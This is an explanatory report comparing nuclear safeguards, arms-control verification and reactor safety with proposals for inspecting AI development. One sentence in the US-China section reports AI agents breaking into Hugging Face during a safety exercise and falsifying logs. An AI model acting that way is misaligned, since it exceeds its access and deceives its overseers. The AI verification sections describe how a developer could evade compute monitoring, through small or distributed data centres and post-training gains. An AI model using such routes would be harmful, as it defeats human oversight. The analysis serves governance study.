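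A few samples exposed a false declaration within months, more than a decade before the first test. Governments had the warning time that the consultants of 1946 had hoped for, but did not find a way to use it.

### Iran up to November 2026

Iran has been through the whole process twice. In 2006 the IAEA board reported it to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. The Council suspended the sanctions under a 2015 nuclear deal, but they returned in 2025 after attempts to restore the deal failed.

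On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, this time because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month.

Until then, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, and the agency could estimate the stockpile closely. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, hence the common estimate of ten bombs. Iran would first have to enrich the material further.

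Several attempts to bring the inspectors back have failed. In September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began in late February 2026. In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, as Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. By late November inspectors had returned to the power reactor at Bushehr, but not to any of the bombed sites.

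The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, after putting it off three times. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action in the Council, so few people expect it to act.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's report of 13 November as saying that the agency could not conclude that there had been no diversion. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, and it did not know where the highly enriched uranium was, or where another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels was. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) recounts that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, when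 the bombing began.

None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA cannot see the material, so it can neither clear Iran nor accuse it. Iran and Western governments have meanwhile hardened their positions. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

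Eslami's complaint resembles the Soviet fear in 1946 that inspections would reveal targets for American bombers. Iran had declared the main facilities that Israel and the United States attacked, and it accuses both countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as a cover for the strikes. Other governments may now consider openness riskier. The strikes explain only part of Iran's behaviour, though, since Iran had failed to account for the uranium traces for years before they began.

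Inspectors depend heavily on the government's cooperation, as Syria shows. The IAEA had open questions about nuclear activities there under Bashar al-Assad, and it settled them after his fall. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi credited the new government's cooperation, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026).

### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union never used safeguards of this kind on each other's weapons. Their treaties dealt with missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large, come from known factories and are often visible to satellites.

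The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries exchanged lists of every such missile and its location. Inspectors then visited the bases to confirm the lists, watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, and could return at short notice to check that none had reappeared. Each country also posted inspectors around the clock at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory needed monitoring because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like part of a banned one.

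A complete ban made the inspectors' work easier, because finding a single forbidden missile would have proved a violation. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) set limits instead, so inspectors had to count weapons. Under START I, signed in 1991, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same fixed number of warheads. Its successor, New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Under New START, inspectors could pick a missile at a base and count the warheads on it.

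The two governments also notified each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon, exchanging more than 25,000 messages in 15 years, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). A satellite photograph or a surprise visit could expose a false message. Together, these checks would have made a large force hard to hide.

The treaties achieved this precision by leaving out whatever was hard to count. New START did not limit warheads in storage, and none of these agreements covered the stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium. Unlike safeguards, the treaties had each side inspect the other, so a government that shut out foreign inspectors could expect to lose its own access. Countries without nuclear weapons cannot put the same pressure on the five that the NPT allows to keep them.

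Good verification did not stop the treaties from breaking down once relations worsened. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia suspended its participation in New START inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026).

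### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in decades. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the limits, but Donald Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a better one. He also wants to include China, which refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, there were no talks. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, cites a source who said Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a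 dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and made no commitments on arms control, according to bdnews24's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The lapse also weakens the five countries' side of the NPT bargain, their promise to pursue disarmament. NPT members meet every few years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without a final document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft forward because he saw that members did not agree.

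The main dispute was over Iran. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Even an agreement would have meant little. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that by the last day negotiators had already cut the call for a successor to New START and every expression of concern about North Korea.

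Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, since the treaty remains in force and earlier conferences also failed, in 2015 over the Middle East and in 2022 over Ukraine. But a country that wanted to leave could now cite unlimited arsenals and attacks on inspected facilities, which it could not have done a few years earlier.

### Why do only nine countries have the bomb?

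In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. People often credit the treaty and its inspectors for the smaller number.

The ability to build a bomb spread much as Kennedy feared, but most of the countries that had it chose not to build one. Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which Asterisk summarises. It named eight countries that might acquire the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half of them eventually built one, although South Africa later dismantled its weapons. McNamara expected many more countries to follow as costs fell. Most did not, though about two dozen countries now keep some ability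 to make a bomb as a hedge.

His advisers had assumed that countries able to build a bomb would come to want one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make a bomb had yet resisted doing so, but he had only three cases to go on. Some of the apparent success of non-proliferation may therefore just reflect a bad forecast. It is more useful to ask what held back the dozen or so countries that seriously considered a bomb from the 1950s onwards.

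Alliances explain why several countries did not build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions among its own allies. This fits Germany, Japan and Australia, but not neutral Sweden, or Britain and France, which built bombs despite having an American guarantee.

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries drew up a list of items they would sell only under safeguards, and later agreed on guidelines for other sensitive sales. These supplier controls made a bomb more expensive and slower to build. They did not stop North Korea or Pakistan, whose scientist A. Q. Khan ran an illicit supply network. Threats of sanctions and military force gave every government more to lose by seeking a bomb, but they have a mixed record against governments already determined to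 build one.

The simplest explanation is that most countries never wanted the bomb. Robichaud comes close to this view when he writes that the great majority weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. He rightly treats this as compatible with the other explanations, since alliances and controls help to produce the lack of interest. A government protected by an ally has less need of a bomb, and export controls and sanctions make one more expensive. The remaining factor is a general sense that respectable countries don't acquire nuclear weapons, which Robichaud thinks may matter more than any of the others.

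The NPT's own effect is the hardest to isolate, because countries that did not want a bomb gave up nothing by signing. Its verification was also weak in the years when many countries were deciding. The best case for the treaty concerns countries that would forgo a bomb if they were sure their neighbours would too. Argentina and Brazil each had a suspect nuclear programme in the 1980s. Inspectors could help there because both governments wanted to be believed. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, alongside the IAEA, and both had joined the NPT by the end of the decade.

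## Could AI development be inspected in the same way?

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence projects would probably one day need "something like an IAEA". Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test whether models met safety standards and limit their deployment. Smaller projects would be exempt. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then implement it.

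Companies have partly taken that first step, but the agency does not exist. Britain and the United States each have an institute that tests frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina (2026) objects in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work or evaluate a training run. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, which published its first assessment in July 2026, but no inspectors.

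Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks, while the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States government, the most powerful opponent of a global regulator, therefore governs the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

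### Why most schemes count chips

An inspectorate needs something it can count, such as advanced chips, which are physical objects that use a great deal of electricity and that very few companies can make. Weights, training data and algorithms are harder to track because they are information, and anyone who has them can easily copy them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could watch this handful of factories and follow every new chip to the data centre that installs it.

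The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on a similar bottleneck in 1946, because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Physics guaranteed that bottleneck, whereas the one in chips depends on how the industry is organised today. A country with enough money and time could build its own supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory think that nobody could do this secretly in the next few years, because the factories are too large and complex.

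### A limit that shrinks

Suppose a treaty required inspections for any training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations or more. A developer has chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, and gets 40 percent of that in practice. A run lasting 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, needs

chips = 10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000

Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that the same result takes a third of the computing. This assumed rate is close to the one in Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast, where ten years of progress bring a 100,000-fold gain, or about 3.2 times a year. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion of about 10,000 H100 chips to 10 megawatts.

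| Years later | Chips needed for the same result | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 1 | 10,700 | 11 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,600 | 3.6 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1.2 megawatts |

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. In this example, the run needs less than 10 megawatts after little more than a year. A cheat who spread the work over a full year instead of 90 days could hide it even better, because it would need only about 300 chips by the end of the third year.

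The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen this quickly. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg in 1945, and the IAEA still counts plutonium in units of 8 kg. Skilled designers can use somewhat less, but the physics of the chain reaction limits how much less. If the requirement had fallen at the same rate as the number of chips in the example, a country could have built the Nagasaki bomb with about 220 grams by 1948.

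A cheat with 1,200 chips would only reproduce a model that the leaders had trained three years earlier. That may be tolerable if the main danger is one country gaining a military lead, but it is much less tolerable if the danger is what the model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The cheat also would not be three years behind if the treaty had stopped everyone else from training stronger models.

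Baker (2023) suggests in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the treaty could lower its limit as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bring more companies and buildings under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a facility can be before each enforcement method stops working, and conclude that the search for hidden data centres would fail first. Inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones leaving the factory.

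### What inspectors would check

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, which would serve the same purpose as the material accounts at a nuclear plant. The register would be easier to keep in one respect, because chips are whole objects and a careful count of them should balance exactly, which plutonium accounts almost never do.

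The difficulty is accounting for the chips that already exist. There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. If 200,000 of these were like the chips in the example, they would be enough for six of the original training runs, or almost 170 of the runs three years later.

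Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch had located only 15 percent of them, though it was looking only for large sites. A government that used permits, sales records and informants would find more. Two of the eight proposals include no way to find hidden sites, the same gap that Iraq exploited in the 1980s.

Inspectors at a data centre would count its chips and then try to establish what the chips were doing. This second task has no close equivalent at a nuclear plant, where it is usually enough to know that the material is still there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into checking whether the developer's declared work happened as described and whether the same chips also did undeclared work.

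To answer the first, a developer would keep records of its training run, including copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors would pick a stretch of the run, repeat it on a small set of computers that both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same weights. To answer the second, they would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the site had done, and subtract what the declared work required:

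unexplained compute = total compute − compute for declared work

This resembles the IAEA's calculation of "material unaccounted for", and it has the same weakness. If a data centre has 120,000 chips and the estimate is accurate to 1 percent, inspectors could miss the work of 1,200 chips, which is enough to complete the example's training run in three years. The error would matter most at the biggest sites, as it does at large reprocessing plants, so inspectors would need other evidence as well.

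Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, and argue that each could verify compliance by itself if it were fully developed. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure their power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

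Inspectors could instead monitor only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents this as a way to collect raw evidence about how a site uses its compute. Inspectors would still have to work out from that evidence whether the site had followed the rules.

Most of the technical methods are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form governments can rely on, including meters built into chips and mathematical proofs that a training run followed the rules. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because they could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they expect that cheats could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done. Governments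 could start using whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon. These work better when more people know about the cheating, and a run on 1,200 chips needs fewer accomplices than a run on 32,000.

### What could escape them

Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by comparing the amount present with the amount recorded. That method would not detect the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A chip register would not reveal the theft either, and the thief would not need to carry out the training run that inspectors were looking for. Running the copy also takes chips, but usually far fewer than training the model did. Alongside inspections, the companies that hold the weights would therefore need to keep them under strict security.

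A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Thirty-two sites with 1,000 chips each would use about 1 megawatt apiece, well below what satellites can reliably find. The sites would have to keep exchanging results, which would slow the training and create network traffic that an intelligence agency might notice. Five of the eight proposals would restrict how fast chips can exchange data, making such a run even harder.

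Developers can improve a model after its main training run by letting it work longer on each problem, connecting it to other software, or training it a little more on carefully chosen examples. A treaty that limited only large training runs would not cover these improvements, so a model that was harmless when inspectors approved it could become dangerous later without any new run above the limit.

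Better algorithms are even harder to control, because a few people can invent them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that if a treaty controls only compute, AI will keep advancing through algorithms and data. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can currently do frontier research, so inspectors might be able to track them. Inspectors would lose that advantage if AI systems took over much of the research.

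*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty meant to close these gaps by combining control of chips with restrictions on research. Countries would move their AI chips into monitored data centres. If inspectors could not verify what some of the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Chip factories whose output nobody could track would have to stop production. The treaty would prohibit some research and require monitoring of other research and of where researchers worked.

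Koopmanschap and Barten think the plan for monitored data centres is technically sufficient, because in the worst case an operator can cut the power to a whole building. They did not assess whether any government would agree to it. The consultants of 1946 rejected inspection partly because inspectors would have had to follow scientists from job to job. The draft accepts that burden. Its drafters call their numerical limits best guesses that need further study, and they would leave many details to later agreements, as the NPT left inspection details to the IAEA and each country.

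### Baker's case for optimism

Baker makes the fullest case that the nuclear record is encouraging, in a 2023 study that he did mostly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He considers only whether governments could verify agreements about training that uses thousands of specialised chips, which would contain built-in mechanisms for checking what they had done. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments have already managed with nuclear weapons.

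Baker first considers secrecy, since companies and armed forces would not want inspectors near their models. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and New START inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design. Governments have also let the IAEA put cameras near secret centrifuges. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. He assumes that a cheat could not use ordinary consumer chips instead, and Koopmanschap and Barten also leave that possibility aside.

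The third difficulty is that governments have no laws or practices to build on. Baker answers that the strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its checks to all declared facilities, and started looking seriously for secret ones only after Iraq's secret weapons program was discovered. Improvements that needed only a majority vote came years sooner than those that national parliaments had to ratify. He therefore recommends starting early with an incomplete system for inspecting AI, whose inspectors already have the legal authority to do more.

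Baker also reviewed the record of nuclear verification and found no known major failures in the strongest system for each type of treaty. For example, a network of about 300 monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's original safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker acknowledged that few governments are known to have attempted serious violations of the stronger systems, so those systems' good record may be partly due to a lack of challenges.

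His advice about starting early is well supported, but his overall conclusion depends on two difficult preparations. The first is to develop secure, private and affordable ways of checking chips, which researchers have not yet done. The second is to let a weak system grow stronger. Nuclear inspectors had about three decades for this before the Additional Protocol, and the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changed in that time. But in the example above, the number of chips falls by a factor of 27 in three years.

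### Objections and replies

Many of the critics in Hatz's review think AI is too general-purpose for this kind of control. A reactor makes electricity and perhaps plutonium, but a data centre may serve hospitals, banks and game developers on the same day. Supporters reply that inspectors could ignore almost all of this work. OpenAI's proposal exempts models below a high threshold, and Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This is a good answer as long as dangerous models need that many chips, but it becomes less convincing as the number falls.

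Private companies also lead in AI, and they fear that inspectors could steal their work. Nuclear inspectors had to deal with industry too, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. A 1998 IAEA history cited by Baker reported no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. But a leak could harm an AI company more, because stolen weights are a finished product, whereas a rival who steals a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuges. That is a reason to favour methods that let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the model.

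AI may also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. A treaty could set out general duties and let a technical body revise the limits by majority vote, which is how the IAEA made its quicker improvements. Governments that distrust the body might refuse to give it that power. The NPT's negotiators worried that flexible rules could be weakened as well as strengthened.

Disagreement about the danger is harder to solve by design, since governments that do not fear a technology have little reason to accept inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that opinion can change quickly after a shock, and even rivals cooperated after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme similarly led to stronger inspections. But a shock helps only if it leaves time to act, and inspectors would have to start with the tools available at the time.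 That is a reason to fund research on inspection tools before governments agree on a treaty.

### Two bargains

Countries that accept inspections will want something in return. Proposals for AI borrow different parts of the nuclear bargain. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is a proposed club of countries that would share AI's benefits and withhold chips from outsiders. He modelled it on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term "NPT+" for an agreement against the spread of a technology, with added rules on how the countries that have it may use it. Haydn Belfield has proposed a similar agreement for hardware, the "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, and an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

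Members of Chips for Peace would have an immediate reason to comply, because otherwise they could lose their supply of chips. The threat works only while the members control that supply. It would do little to restrain a country that could make enough advanced chips for itself, and the countries most likely to do so are the large rivals that an agreement most needs to include.

NPT+ would also limit what the leading countries do, so it could apply to rivals inside the agreement. Those limits would be hard to inspect, because they would cover what a model does every day, not a single large training run. Countries without frontier AI would also give up more than most NPT members did, since most governments never wanted a nuclear bomb but nearly all want advanced AI for their economies. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that agreements built around a club of advanced countries could deepen the divide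 between those countries and the rest, a complaint many countries already make about the NPT.

One concession from the nuclear talks could help with either bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants, which Baker says was reportedly critical in easing that concern. Similarly, the United States and China could be the first to open their commercial data centres to inspection.

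### Washington and Beijing since September 2026

The two governments have so far agreed to much less. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not limited to systems far more capable than people. China called it an AI dialogue in a statement that was otherwise almost the same. Both texts are in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

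The incident channel is closer to a Cold War hotline than to the IAEA. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that it might be used to warn the other country when an AI agent, a system that acts without step-by-step instructions, breaks into computers there. This has already happened between companies, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on.

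The United States and China do not appear to have settled this. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

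Competition over chips continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could hold AI back at the regional summit there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

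On 20 November, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and the Chinese state news agency's, which mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, compliance would be very hard to verify, because a weapon could look the same from outside whether or not a person approved its actions.

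Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead and wants to stay there, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still expects talks to help each side understand the risks. Neither government has announced anything that would let its inspectors into the other's data centres. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

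## How did nuclear reactors become safer?

An operator who wants to run a reactor safely can still lose control of it, so reactor safety is a different problem from safeguards inspection, which tries to catch governments that break their promises. Engineers have tried to prevent loss of control by building several layers of protection and calculating how often all of them would fail together. Three major accidents each exposed a mistaken assumption, and many of today's rules and organisations were created after them.

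### Layers and probabilities

Delayed neutrons keep a chain reaction slow enough to manage, and control rods can stop it within seconds. But the fuel keeps producing heat because fragments of the split nuclei continue to decay. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants, explains that the heat falls quickly to a few percent of its operating level and then declines much more slowly. In a large reactor, a few percent is still tens of megawatts. If nothing removes this heat, the cooling water boils away and the fuel melts.

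Engineers call their general approach to reactor safety "defence in depth". The NRC's *Defense in depth* defines this as giving a plant several independent layers of protection, so that its safety never depends on a single one. *Safety*, by the American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, lists three physical barriers: the fuel rods, the reactor vessel with its cooling system, and a containment building of steel-reinforced concrete. Backup pumps, trained operators and emergency plans add further layers.

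Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor's safety systems will fail. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers can then estimate the failure rate of a system that has never failed from records of how often its parts fail.

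Suppose a plant loses its grid connection once every ten years. Two diesel generators can then power the cooling pumps, and each fails one time in 100. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the fuel until the power returns, but it fails one time in 20. The expected frequency of a melted core is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0000005 per year

or once in 2 million years. This multiplication works only if the failures have nothing to do with each other. The table shows what happens if they share a cause.

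| Assumption | Calculation | Core melts |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 1 in 2 million years |
| A tenth of each diesel's failures, such as those from bad fuel, hit both | 0.1 × 0.00108 × 0.05 | 1 in 185,000 years |
| A flood that disables everything comes once in 1,000 years | about 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 years |

A third diesel generator would make the first figure 100 times better but do nothing about the flood. Protecting against a shared cause requires making the layers different from each other, for example by putting one generator on higher ground.

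### Three accidents and the assumptions behind them

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down after a fault in its water supply. A valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators did not know the valve was open, and no instrument showed the water level in the core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. The NRC explains that plant staff assumed a high level there meant water covered the core. That assumption was false with the valve stuck open. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the pressurizer from overfilling, and about half the core melted.

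The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also misread the water level. That reactor was running at low power, so they had time to recover, but nobody made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the agency tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and emergency planning, operator training and the design of controls for human use also changed.

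The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Operators wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The reactor's power fell too low, and they withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. In this reactor design, the reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections below the parts that absorb neutrons, so inserting them could briefly strengthen the reaction at the bottom of the core. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor.

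The operators had assumed that the button would always shut the reactor down. Soviet specialists had seen the control-rod effect at another plant in 1983 but had not clearly warned operators about it. Soviet officials first blamed the staff, but in 1992 an IAEA advisory group put much more weight on the reactor's design and on poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Engineers modified the control rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of this type. Governments also agreed to notify each other quickly of accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

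At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a flood made the backup power systems fail together. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the plant off from the grid, its three running reactors shut down, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant. Its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for about 6 metres. The water disabled nearly all the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three cores melted over the following days. One air-cooled generator in a separate building kept working and supplied enough power to save the two reactors nearby.

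TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for more study and did not build defences in time. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, blames collusion between the government and TEPCO, which included letting the company inspect itself (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). In 2012 Japan created a new regulator, separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. American operators bought portable pumps and generators to bring to a damaged reactor.

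### How many people died?

The radiation released at Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health. At Chernobyl, two workers died on the night of the accident, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of acute radiation sickness within months. Doctors have found thousands of thyroid cancers among people who were children at the time. Most patients survived, and a UN scientific committee counted 15 deaths from thyroid cancer by 2005.

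Estimates of the eventual total are much higher. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, expected up to 4,000 deaths among about 600,000 of the most exposed people. A World Health Organization report the next year added about 5,000 among millions of others in contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner (2006), in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide.

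The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different populations. Most of the additional people received very small doses, and their estimated deaths depend on the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. A typical estimate is a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If 100 million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, the model predicts

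100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5,000 deaths

Nobody could detect these deaths among the 20 million or so people in such a population who would die of cancer anyway. The model may overstate or understate the risk at such low doses, and the data cannot show which.

At Fukushima, nobody died of acute radiation sickness, though in 2018 the Japanese government accepted that one worker's fatal lung cancer was linked to radiation. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson (2012) predicted about 130 eventual cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100, while the UN scientific committee expects no detectable increase among residents. The evacuation probably killed far more people than the radiation will. Fukushima prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among old people moved out of hospitals and care homes. That count includes some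 deaths from hardship caused by the earthquake and tsunami rather than the nuclear accident.

### Forecast against record

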